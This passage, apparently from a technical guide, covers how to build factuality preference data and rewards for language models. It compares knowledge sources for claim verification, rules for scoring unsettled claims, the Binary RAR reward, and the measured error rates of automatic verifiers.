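The filter removed most of the gain from the factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues think the classifier was probably too inaccurate and added noise to the precision scores. In their examples, it mistakenly marked as factual a sentence calling the impact of the American Revolution "far-reaching" and another saying its ideals still inspire people around the world.

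A filter can also remove sentences that need checking. If it dropped the second sentence of the Ellquist biography, it would remove both the false claim of 40 species and the true claim about Uppsala, and precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 (5/6). An answer with the same facts in a different order might keep both claims and be ranked lower. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and they trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for part of the drop.

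Their result does not rule out filtering with a better classifier. Claimify also starts by selecting verifiable content, but it uses the question and the surrounding sentences as context. When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, it can remove the opinion and keep the fact.

### What to inspect before paying for verification

Ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts, at 25 claims per answer, produce a million claims to verify. Reading a few hundred of them first takes little work by comparison. The sample should include several answers to the same prompt, because a splitting error that affects some answers more than others can change their ranking.

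- Read each claim without the answer. *TriQua* (2026) has a model do this, looking for pronouns and for phrases such as "the study" that leave open which one is meant. Widely known things such as the Moon are exempt.
- Compare the claim with its sentence. A name that the extractor filled in wrongly makes the verifier check something the answer never stated.
- Mark opinions, advice, headings, bare titles and remarks about the answer itself, then count them per answer.
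- Read the whole list for one answer at once to find repeated claims and trivial fragments. An extractor that works sentence by sentence cannot notice that it extracted the same fact two paragraphs earlier.
- Look for claims joined by "and". Most should be split, but a claim about cause or influence may have to stay whole.
- Go back to the answer and look for checkable statements that produced no claim, especially names, dates and numbers.
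- Run the extractor again on the same answers and compare T for each. If it changes by several claims, a fixed set of rules for merging and dropping claims may help, and the developer can extract twice and discard pairs whose order depends on the run.

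## Choosing the knowledge source

Even a clean list of claims can get very different scores depending on the verifier's source. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested this by having the same verifier check the same biography claims against two sources. The untrained Llama-3.1 8B had a precision of 0.351 against web search results and 0.140 against the subject's own Wikipedia article. Under web search, every tuned model that wrote full-length biographies scored within about 0.07 of the untrained one, so changing the source moved the score about three times as far as any of the training methods did.

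Developers mostly choose among the four sources below. VERI-DPO is a 2026 method for summarizing hospital stays.

| Knowledge source | Used in | What the verifier reads | True claims likely to find no support | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's Wikipedia article | FActScore, FactTune | five passages from that article | details that appear only in other articles or outside Wikipedia | fixed on the day of the copy |
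| All of Wikipedia | FLAME | ten passages that match the prompt | side remarks, recent events, obscure subjects | fixed on the day of the copy |
| Web search | SAFE, VeriScore | in VeriScore, up to ten titles and snippets per claim | claims whose evidence is spread over long documents | current, but results vary between runs |
| A closed record | VERI-DPO | sentences from one patient's notes | anything that nobody wrote down | up to date as of the last note |

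### One Wikipedia article or all of them

FActScore searches a copy of English Wikipedia from April 1, 2023. The retriever returns five passages from the article about the person in the prompt, each up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Min and colleagues tried keyword matching and two neural retrievers, and the verifier did about equally well with all three.

Tian and colleagues preferred Wikipedia to Google results because its articles are fairly consistent and high quality. They note that this setup doesn't suit niche fields, where good reference texts may not exist or may be hard to find automatically.

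Searching a single article keeps out evidence about other people with the same name, but it also excludes facts that appear elsewhere in Wikipedia. For example, the article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's article doesn't mention the newspaper. A human fact-checker in the FActScore study marked the true claim that he worked there as unsupported.

FLAME searches a full copy of Wikipedia from December 20, 2021. A retriever fetches 20 passages, a second model reorders them, and the verifier reads the best ten. The retriever searches with the user's instruction rather than each claim, so the verifier checks every claim in an answer against the same ten passages. If the user asks for a brief history of coffee, those passages probably cover its origins and trade. They may not support a true claim about Bach's *Coffee Cantata*, even though Wikipedia has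 an article on it.

Lin and colleagues' verifier agreed with a human ranking of answers only slightly better when it read ten passages instead of five. They ranked the answers by the number of errors the verifier found, and the correlation with the human ranking was 0.32 with five passages and 0.34 with ten, where 1 means the same order.

A frozen copy also goes out of date. A copy of Wikipedia from December 2021 describes Elizabeth II as the reigning queen, but she died in September 2022. A verifier using that copy will reject the true claim that she died and accept the false claim that she still reigns. The copy should therefore be at least as recent as the training data of the model that writes the answers.

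With a frozen copy, every run uses the same evidence. *IUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, used one for this reason. Its prompts came from LongFact, whose designers intended the answers to be checked with Google. The study kept only 50 of the 2,280 prompts, all on subjects with their own Wikipedia entries.

Wikipedia occasionally contradicts itself. In the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the main text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. Such conflicts seem rare in biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that fact-checkers had rejected in answers from PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, and traced only one to an inconsistent article.

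### Web search results

VeriScore searches Google for the text of each claim. Its verifier reads the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results, but it doesn't open the pages. Song and colleagues had annotators judge the results for 320 claims. The first result supported or contradicted its claim in 35.6% of cases, results six to nine in 27% to 29%, and the tenth in 13.3%.

Snippets work best for claims that resemble encyclopedia sentences. One claim in the study was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era, so the verifier rejected the claim. Song and colleagues searched further and found no evidence either way. They conclude that this system often can't show whether an unsupported claim is false.

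Web pages also vary in reliability, and VeriScore does not filter them. It accepts a claim only if no result contradicts any part of it, so one wrong page can keep it from accepting a true claim. In the human study, only seven of the 320 claims (2.2%) had both supporting and contradicting results.

A developer could first rate the websites for credibility. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking, does this for the pages that models retrieve, using scores from Media Bias Fact Check. Those scores cover only Western sources, so they would not work for prompts in many non-Western languages.

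Search results change from day to day, which can affect a comparison between two answers. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts, its score changed by 1.5 points. That difference could be chance, and the verifier may have caused some of it. They then used a single session to score the models they were comparing. A developer labeling pairs can likewise check all answers to a prompt together and save the results.

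### A closed record: VERI-DPO

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* introduces VERI-DPO for writing the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. VERI-DPO checks claims against the patient's own notes, since no encyclopedia or public website lists the drugs a particular patient received.

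The records contain 4,787 notes for 100 patients. Clinicians had already labeled 13,070 claims from hospital-course summaries against these records. The researchers used 72 patients for training, 8 for tuning the settings and 20 for testing. They removed the discharge summaries from the evidence because these contain the text that the model has to write. For each claim, a keyword search ranks only that patient's notes, and then the sentences in them.

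The verifier is Med42-8B, a medical language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the clinicians' labels. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Supported** means that the notes establish the claim, such as a course of antibiotics for pneumonia.
- **Not Supported** means that the notes contradict the claim, such as a bypass operation when they document a different procedure.
- **Not Addressed** means that the evidence is missing or insufficient. For example, the notes may list fluids and creatinine values without showing that creatinine improved after the fluids.

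The verifier's individual verdicts were unreliable. Even when it flagged a contradiction by a wide margin, it was right only about 29% of the time, and these flags caught about 18% of the contradicted claims. The flags were still better than chance, since about 8% of all claims were contradicted.

To use that information, the researchers compared whole summaries. Llama-3.1 8B wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts. Each summary gained one point per supported claim and lost three per contradicted claim and half a point per unaddressed claim. It also received a small bonus for the number of claims, up to 12, and penalties for repetition and boilerplate. The two summaries in a pair had to differ by at least two points in score and by at most six in claim count. The chosen summary could have at most two contradicted claims, and the rejected one needed at least one wide-margin flag. These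 rules left 1,513 pairs. By the verifier's count, the chosen summaries averaged 0.5 contradicted claims and the rejected ones 4.8.

| Share of claims judged contradicted | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 test patients, VERI-DPO's own verifier | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| 20 test patients, GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 other patients, VERI-DPO's own verifier | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 other patients, GPT-4o | 11.2% | 10.2% |

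The GPT-4o results matter more because VERI-DPO's verifier also made the training labels. The verifier searched the patient's whole record, while GPT-4o had only the excerpts in the summarizer's prompt, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

On the test patients, GPT-4o counted 14.6 supported claims per summary for the tuned model, up from 12.0 for the original, so the tuned model did not achieve its lower error rate by writing less. Two researchers who work on clinical text, neither a practicing clinician, compared the old and new summaries without knowing which was which. They found the tuned model's summary more faithful in 56 of 100 judgments and the original's in 18.

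The choice of pairs also mattered. In a separate three-run comparison, GPT-4o labeled 7.4% of the model's claims as contradicted after training on the verifier's pairs, compared with 10.2% after training on random pairs. The gain on the 1,000 other patients was small, and their records came from the same hospital as the training data.

A closed record can also have gaps, or the search may retrieve too few facts. *VeriFact* (2025) also checks clinical text against patient records. Its verdicts on human-written summaries agreed with reference labels 52.5% of the time with five retrieved facts from the current admission, and 60.7% with 50 facts. Including earlier admissions raised these figures to 54.0% and 62.8%.

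VERI-DPO's summarizer learns to stay close to evidence in its prompt, whereas the models in FactTune and FLAME answer from memory. VERI-DPO's results therefore don't show how well a closed record would work for training a model to recall facts.

### Why the web and Wikipedia disagree

For the comparison at the start of this section, Amatya and colleagues used 489 biography prompts and a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. A keyword search picked 25-word windows from the subject's article. The untrained model's answers averaged about 27.6 claims. Web search supported 12.0 of them and the article supported 5.5, and the two verdicts agreed on 73% of claims. Those figures imply roughly this breakdown per answer:

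| | Article supports the claim | Article does not |
|---|---|---|
| Web search supports the claim | 5 | 7 |
| Web search does not | 0.5 | 15 |

Across the models, the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Web search also supported almost all the claims that the article supported.

Some of the seven claims with only web support are filler rather than gaps in Wikipedia. For example, a garden designer's biography may include general statements about garden designers, which the web can confirm but the subject's article has no reason to include. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's web-supported total from 12.0 to 10.6, so filler accounts for at most about 1.4 of the seven. The keyword search may also have missed passages that express a claim in other words. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their own verifier and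 found that the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence in 70% of them.

Min and colleagues had earlier found fewer gaps in Wikipedia. They searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for only three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. In the table above, the web supports 7 of the 22 claims that the article doesn't, or about a third. Min's sample was small, and the fact-checkers had already set irrelevant claims aside.

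The source also changed the models' ranking. Under web search, the reproductions of FLAME and of Chen and colleagues' online reinforcement learning scored slightly below the untrained model. Under Wikipedia, both scored above it, though only the difference for the reinforcement learning model was statistically significant.

Changing the knowledge source does not always change which model scores higher. Amatya and colleagues also tested FactAlign, a 2024 method that trains on answers and sentences labeled good or bad. On a score combining precision with the number of supported claims, its released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 with a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

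Narrow evidence can also penalize better-informed writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five language models. When verifiers could use only the source document, all five models scored higher than the human writers. When verifiers could also use web evidence, the human score recovered, because the human writers had added true background missing from the document.

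### How missing facts change the pairs

Two more invented biographies of the botanist Ragna Ellquist contain eight claims each. Answer C covers only what a reader would expect to find in her encyclopedia article and gets two numbers wrong. Answer D has four claims from the article and four about her first teaching post, her garden and her letters. All eight are true, but the last four appear only on a local museum's website.

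| Evidence | Precision of C | Precision of D | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search that finds the museum's site | 0.75 | 1.00 | D |
| Her encyclopedia article | 0.75 | 0.50 | C |

With the article as the source, DPO would train the model toward C's two errors and away from D's true details.

Suppose the verifier never accepts a false claim, and the source contains a share $c$ of an answer's true claims. An answer whose true precision is $p$ then has a measured precision of $c \times p$. If $c$ is the same for both answers in a pair, their order stays the same but the margin shrinks. At $c = 0.4$, a true difference of 0.25 becomes 0.10, which may fall below the minimum margin for keeping the pair.

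If coverage $c$ differs between the two answers, the label can be wrong. An answer with true precision 0.9 and coverage 0.6 scores 0.54, while one with true precision 0.7 and coverage 0.8 scores 0.56 and becomes the chosen answer. Over many pairs, labels from a narrow source would favor answers that repeat what the source contains.

That preference might help, because models also make more mistakes about obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Training toward well-documented facts could therefore remove errors along with true details. Amatya and colleagues rescored finished models but did not relabel the pairs and retrain, so their comparison can't show which effect is larger.

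### Matching the source to the prompts

The subject's own Wikipedia article suits biographies of well-known people and questions about common medical conditions. A full copy of Wikipedia suits general questions that touch several articles, such as the history of coffee, especially if the search uses the claim as well as the prompt. Web search is better for recent events, local subjects and varied user requests. A closed record suits summaries of documents given to the model, but if the summaries may add background, the verifier also needs outside evidence.

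A project can use more than one source. *Beyond Precision* (2026) checks biographies against Wikipedia and answers on LongFact's 38 topics against Google results. But all answers to one prompt need the same source, or their scores aren't comparable.

A small test can show whether the source covers the prompts well enough:

1. Sample answers to about 50 of the planned prompts, including some on obscure subjects, and check them with the intended source.
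2. Draw 100 rejected claims at random and have a person look for each one more widely. If 32 turn out to be true, the real share is probably between 23% and 41%. With Min and colleagues' three out of 30, the range is about 2% to 27%.
3. Give the annotators fixed rules. Amatya and colleagues' annotators labeled the web and Wikipedia evidence separately, as supporting the claim, not supporting it or not settling it. They could not use their own knowledge, and evidence about another person with the same name did not count.
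4. Score the best and worst answer to each prompt again with a second source, and count the pairs that change order. Even a source that misses many true claims is usable if it misses about as many in both answers.
5. Read the claims behind each reversal. If most concern recent events, a newer copy of Wikipedia may be enough. If most concern obscure details, the developer can switch to web search or drop those prompts.

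## Scoring claims that the evidence does not settle

Even a well-matched source leaves some claims unsettled. Suppose a biography of Ragna Ellquist states that she wrote *Mosses of the North*, that it was published in 1938 and that she named her dog after Linnaeus. Her encyclopedia article confirms that she wrote the book, dates it to 1948 and never mentions a dog. The first claim is supported, the second is contradicted and the third is unsettled. FActScore and VeriScore put the last two in one class, so the claim about the dog lowers the biography's precision as much as the wrong year does.

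### How many claims stay open

Song and colleagues defined three verdicts based on the parts of a claim, such as the event, the year and the place. A claim is supported if the search results back every part and contradict none. It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part and no result backs that part. It is inconclusive if the results contain no evidence, or conflicting evidence, about a part.

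A claim can meet two of these definitions at once, for example when the results contradict its year and contain nothing about its place. One false part makes the whole claim false, so a labeling rule should mark such a claim as contradicted.

The annotators who judged the search results for 320 claims also gave each claim one of these verdicts.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55.0% |
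| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, results silent about a part | 128 | 40.0% |
| Inconclusive, results in conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

Together, the two inconclusive classes make up 42.2% of the claims. Careless annotation probably doesn't explain this, because all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. Of the 144 claims without support, 135 were inconclusive and only nine were contradicted. Song and colleagues merged the inconclusive and contradicted claims into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare, so most claims that VeriScore counts against an answer are unsettled rather than shown to be false.

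They also tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims, picked at random, by opening the web pages and searching further. Two were too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who found Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a summer afternoon. They confirmed one claim, that the programming framework Google Angular supports dependency injection. The search snippets had not mentioned that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of the page did. A popular science article weakly contradicted a claim that the reactions inside a battery slow down as it discharges. The other 11 remained unsettled. Fifteen claims are too few to estimate how many unsettled claims are true, but the results suggest that a little more searching seldom settles a claim.

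### Silence and refutation

A verifier that can choose among three verdicts may still reject a claim just because the evidence doesn't mention it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) wrote a rule to prevent this. They had three language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-4.1 nano then checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample against Wikipedia or a list of 133 vetted websites.

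The verifier's prompt states that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and allows the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence contains an explicit statement that conflicts with the claim. In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that a school opened in 1920. The verdict is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850, but must be "insufficient" if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. Software also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the verifier's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

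Saeed and Razniewski justify the rule by arguing that a verifier without it treats evidence that omits a fact as evidence against that fact. This inflates the number of claims labeled false and makes gaps in the evidence look like errors in the article.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on scientific claims that expert databases had already confirmed or rejected. The verifiers could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". On 406 molecular biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the databases only 52.2% of the time when it read five retrieved abstracts per claim. It refuted too many claims because it treated a lack of support as refutation.

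The effect was larger for 85 claims about long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei, 77 of them true. With five abstracts per claim, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the database on 18% and answered "uncertain" on 2%. The other 80% of its answers were wrong, so it must have refuted at least about 60 of the true claims, even if it got all eight false ones wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on 32% of the same claims, so the number of unsettled claims depends on the verifier as well as the source.

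The rule in *LLMpedia* reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A human expert reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones.

### Four formulas

Besides its S supported claims, an answer has C contradicted claims and U unsettled ones, so that T = S + C + U. If a share q of the unsettled claims is in fact true, and the other verdicts are right, the answer's true precision is

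$$\frac{S + qU}{T}$$

The developer doesn't know q, and each scoring rule amounts to a guess about it.

| Rule | Score | Implied share of unsettled claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | S / T | none |
| Leave them out | S / (S + C) | the same share as among the settled claims |
| Give part credit | (S + wU) / T | w, a number the developer picks between 0 and 1 |
| Look only for contradictions | (S + U) / T | all |

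Two more biographies of Ellquist show how much the guess can matter. Answer E mostly covers her published work and has two false claims and one unsettled claim. Answer F has one false claim and three unsettled ones, about a childhood illness, a quarrel with her publisher and the dog.

| | S | C | U | S / T | S / (S + C) | Part credit, w = 0.5 | (S + U) / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer E | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
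| Answer F | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Counting unsettled claims as false makes E the chosen answer, leaving them out makes F the chosen answer, and giving them half credit produces a tie. If the model remembered the three details correctly, F has a true precision of 0.9 and is the better answer. If it invented them, F's true precision is 0.6 and E is better, but the verdicts on the claims are the same in both cases.

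#### Counting unsettled claims as false

This rule discourages invented details, because the source will rarely support them. It also discourages true claims about obscure subjects, which the source often omits. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected S/T only if the probability that the verifier marks the claim as supported is higher than the current S/T. For example, if the source covers only 30% of true facts about minor botanists, adding one such fact to an answer that scores 0.7 lowers its expected score.

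#### Leaving them out

This score penalizes neither true but obscure details nor inventions that can't be checked. If Answer F added 20 more anecdotes that no source mentions, its score would stay at 0.86, while its S/T would fall from 0.60 to 0.20.

Scores can differ widely depending on how unsettled claims are treated. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski evaluated 567 articles by GPT-5 mini about subjects that Wikipedia covers. The average score was 97.1% when they left unsettled claims out and 68.4% when they counted them as unsupported. The verifier found 30.5% of the claims unsettled and refuted 1.2%.

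The models had chosen their own subjects by following links from one article to the next. S/T fell from 84.6% for articles two links from the starting point to 56.0% for articles six links away, while S/(S + C) fell only from 98.7% to 96.5%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about remote subjects and that the evaluation fails to confirm what the model knows. But a model that invents details where no source can contradict it would produce the same figures, and the verdicts do not show how many of the unsettled claims were true.

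Leaving unsettled claims out of the score also makes answers harder to rank. At the rates in Song and colleagues' study, an answer with 25 claims has about 14 settled ones, and each settled claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted. If errors occur independently, about half of these answers contain no contradicted claim and tie at 1.0. The order of the rest depends on one or two "contradicted" verdicts, and the human expert in *LLMpedia* trusted that kind of verdict least.

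#### Giving part credit

The best value of w is the share of unsettled claims that are true. The developer can estimate it by having people research a sample of these claims, ideally a separate sample for each type of prompt.

If w, the credit given to an unsettled claim, is too large, the score rewards padding. Adding an unsettled claim raises an answer's score whenever w is higher than that score, so with w = 0.5, an answer scoring 0.4 gains from every unsettled claim it adds. Low scores are common for obscure subjects, where models also invent the most.

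The credit for an unsettled claim can also be negative, as in VERI-DPO's scoring of hospital summaries. A penalty makes sense there because the summary should contain only what is in the notes.

### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

The remaining rule looks only for contradictions and doesn't need a separate verdict on each claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) replaced the claim-by-claim score with one check of the whole answer, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. The team, which is not the one that trained against VeriScore, used it for online reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters.

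1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects WildChat conversations whose answers contain checkable facts. The developers search Google with each recorded answer and save up to ten web pages. They drop prompts with fewer than three pages.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the saved pages.
4. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date, name, quantity or cause. Its instructions are to accept omissions, paraphrases and extra information that the passages don't mention.
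5. The answer receives its reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

6. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. A separate penalty holds the model close to its starting point.

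Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that this signal is less noisy than a continuous score. Binary RAR doesn't depend on a claim extractor, and an answer can't earn partial credit through changes of style that mislead the scorer. Missing evidence does little harm, because if the passages are irrelevant to all eight answers, every answer scores 1 and the rewards don't push the model in any direction.

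The binary reward is also more fragile in one respect, because one claim wrongly marked as contradicted takes it from 1 to 0, while one mistaken verdict in an answer with 25 claims changes S/T by 0.04. Which kind of noise matters more has to be tested, and they compared the binary reward with a continuous one, the share of claims that VeriScore's method marks as supported. The long-answer column below gives the share of extracted claims that a separate GPT-4.1 mini verifier did not find supported. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness by having a language model compare answers.

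| Model and training | Errors, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, continuous VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
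| Online, continuous VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

On long answers from the larger model, Binary RAR was only three points better than the continuous reward. Its advantage was clearer on short questions and in helpfulness, which the continuous reward lowered by 12.5 points in the larger model. However, the two did not train for equally long, because the developers stopped the continuous run at 1,000 steps, instead of the typical 2,000, to limit damage to general skills.

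Much of the gain on short questions came from declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a dataset about both well-known and obscure entities, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

Binary RAR does not penalize unsettled claims, yet training with it shortened biographies by Qwen3-8B from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. One probable reason is that every extra claim adds another chance of a contradiction. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a passage, an answer with 30 claims gets the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims gets it 49% of the time. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, this pressure to make fewer claims led to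 short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty stopped this.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two rewards. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict, (S + U)/T, led the model to add true but less relevant statements. Converting VeriScore to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 still lowered helpfulness, and so did having the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. They conclude that the reward must both check the whole answer and take only two values.

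The Binary RAR paper did not use its score to build DPO pairs or supervised training data, because for many prompts all the sampled answers get the same score. If one answer in 20 is free of contradictions, eight samples will all score 0 about two thirds of the time, and in those cases the prompt yields no pair. An answer with one contradiction also ties with one that has ten, so a developer can't rank the failures or measure a margin. The published results therefore support Binary RAR as a reward for online reinforcement learning, not as a way to label a fixed set of pairs.

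### A second comparison of the two rewards

*Only Say What You Know* compares the rewards on five models and finds almost no difference. Its continuous reward is the share of supported claims plus a bonus that grows with the logarithm of their number and a language model's rating of relevance. It scores the results with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a target, and averages the scores over five sets of prompts.

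| Model | F1, untrained | F1, continuous | F1, Binary RAR | Precision, untrained | Precision, continuous | Precision, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

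The two rewards give F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other on every model. Neither helped the two smaller Qwen models much. The Llama models improved because they made more supported claims, not because a larger share of their claims had support.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, especially for Qwen3-8B. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that Binary RAR cut that model's errors on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in *Only Say What You Know* the model's precision on biographies was 30.7% before Binary RAR training and 29.6% after. The bonuses for detail and relevance may explain why the continuous reward did less harm in the later study, but they don't explain why Binary RAR didn't help there. The studies scored answers with different verifiers and evidence, and the later one ran both rewards as baselines for a competing method. The independent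 reproduction by Amatya and colleagues did not include Binary RAR.

### Labeling pairs when q is unknown

For offline pairs, the developer can store all three verdicts and choose the formula later, since recomputing a score requires no new verification. The stored verdicts also show which pairs depend on that choice. The difference between two answers' part-credit scores changes linearly with w, so if the same answer wins under S/T (w = 0) and (S + U)/T (w = 1), it wins at every value in between. Answers E and F fail this test, so the developer can drop the pair or have a person check the facts about the dog.

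The test assumes that unsettled claims are equally likely to be true in both answers. A stricter version drops this assumption and requires the chosen answer's S/T to be higher than the rejected answer's (S + U)/T. If the settled verdicts are right, the chosen answer then has a larger share of true claims even if all its unsettled claims are false and all the rejected answer's are true. But when 42% of the claims in each answer are unsettled, the chosen answer's S/T must exceed the rejected answer's by more than 0.42, and few pairs will qualify.

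## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

The formulas for unsettled claims all treat the verifier's other verdicts as correct, but many of those verdicts are wrong. Two numbers describe the errors. The true-support rate, a, is the probability that the verifier marks a true claim as supported. The false-support rate, b, is the probability that it marks a false claim as supported. A perfect verifier has a = 1 and b = 0. If a and b are equal, the verdicts carry no information about which claims are true.

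When a share p of an answer's claims is true, the measured precision is on average

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the verifier accepts a true claim with probability a = 0.8 and a false claim with probability b = 0.3, and 60 of an answer's 100 claims are true. On average, it accepts 48 true claims and 12 false ones, so the measured precision is 0.60, which is correct even though the verifier has also rejected 12 true claims. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are accurate.

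Most tests of verifiers use human labels as ground truth. The annotators usually judged only whether some evidence supports a claim, so "false" in these tests also includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

### Where the errors come from

The first cause of wrong verdicts is retrieval, which accounted for 21 of the 30 that Min and colleagues examined. Some claims are hard to check with any search. For example, showing that an actor did not appear in a film can require reading the whole article.

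Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, measured retrieval on a wider range of subjects. Ten annotators with fact-checking experience worked in pairs on 94 ChatGPT answers, and a third person joined when a pair could not agree. For each of 661 claims, software searched Google and picked five passages. The annotators judged 472 claims true and 159 false, and could not decide on 30. The passages alone were not enough to settle 222 claims, including 125 of the true ones (26%) and 76 of the false ones (48%). If a verifier rejected every claim that the passages could not settle, its *a* could not exceed about 0.74.

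The second cause is misreading. In five of Min and colleagues' 30 errors, other passages distracted the verifier, which gave the right verdict when it saw only the correct passage. Wang and colleagues tested reading separately by having people label 3,305 pairs of a claim and a passage according to whether the passage supported the claim, refuted it or was irrelevant. ChatGPT matched the people's labels on 57% of pairs, and RoBERTa, an older model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, matched them on 61%. ChatGPT was especially poor at recognizing refutations.

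The form of the question also affects how often the verifier is wrong. Min and colleagues tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the model's answer with the claim. For the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was what his job is. The model answered "Vice President", which was also correct but didn't match the claim, so the verifier rejected the claim. Asking "True or False?" worked much better.

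The third cause is that the verifier relies on something other than evidence about the right person. A Llama verifier accepted the unsupported claim that Oboh is Nigerian whether or not it was given passages, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to an association between names and nationalities. Evidence about a namesake can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues' three annotators gave three different labels to the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. One search result gave her birthplace as Maracaibo, and another was a Facebook profile of someone from São Paulo.

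### FActScore and SAFE against human labels

Min and colleagues report that their best automatic scores, averaged over many biographies, came within two percentage points of the human ones. They also report F1 scores for spotting unsupported claims, which together with the gap between the averages give approximate values of a and b.

One verifier tested on InstructGPT's biographies accepts a claim only if both Llama 7B and a second check accept it. The second check hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that word is. Out of 1,000 claims, people found 425 supported and 575 unsupported, while the verifier rejected 589. The F1 score is twice the number of correct rejections divided by the sum of 575 and 589. It was 0.832, so about 484 rejections were correct. The verifier therefore accepted about 91 unsupported claims and rejected about 105 supported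 ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the verifier rated 41.1% of claims as supported, close to the human 42.5%.

The table repeats this calculation for four verifiers and two writers. The results are approximate because the published scores average over answers while F1 pools all claims.

| Verifier | Score, InstructGPT (human: 42.5%) | a | b | Score, ChatGPT (human: 58.3%) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
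| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 90.1% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 65.1% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Llama 7B with passages | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.31 | 75.4% | 0.93 | 0.51 |
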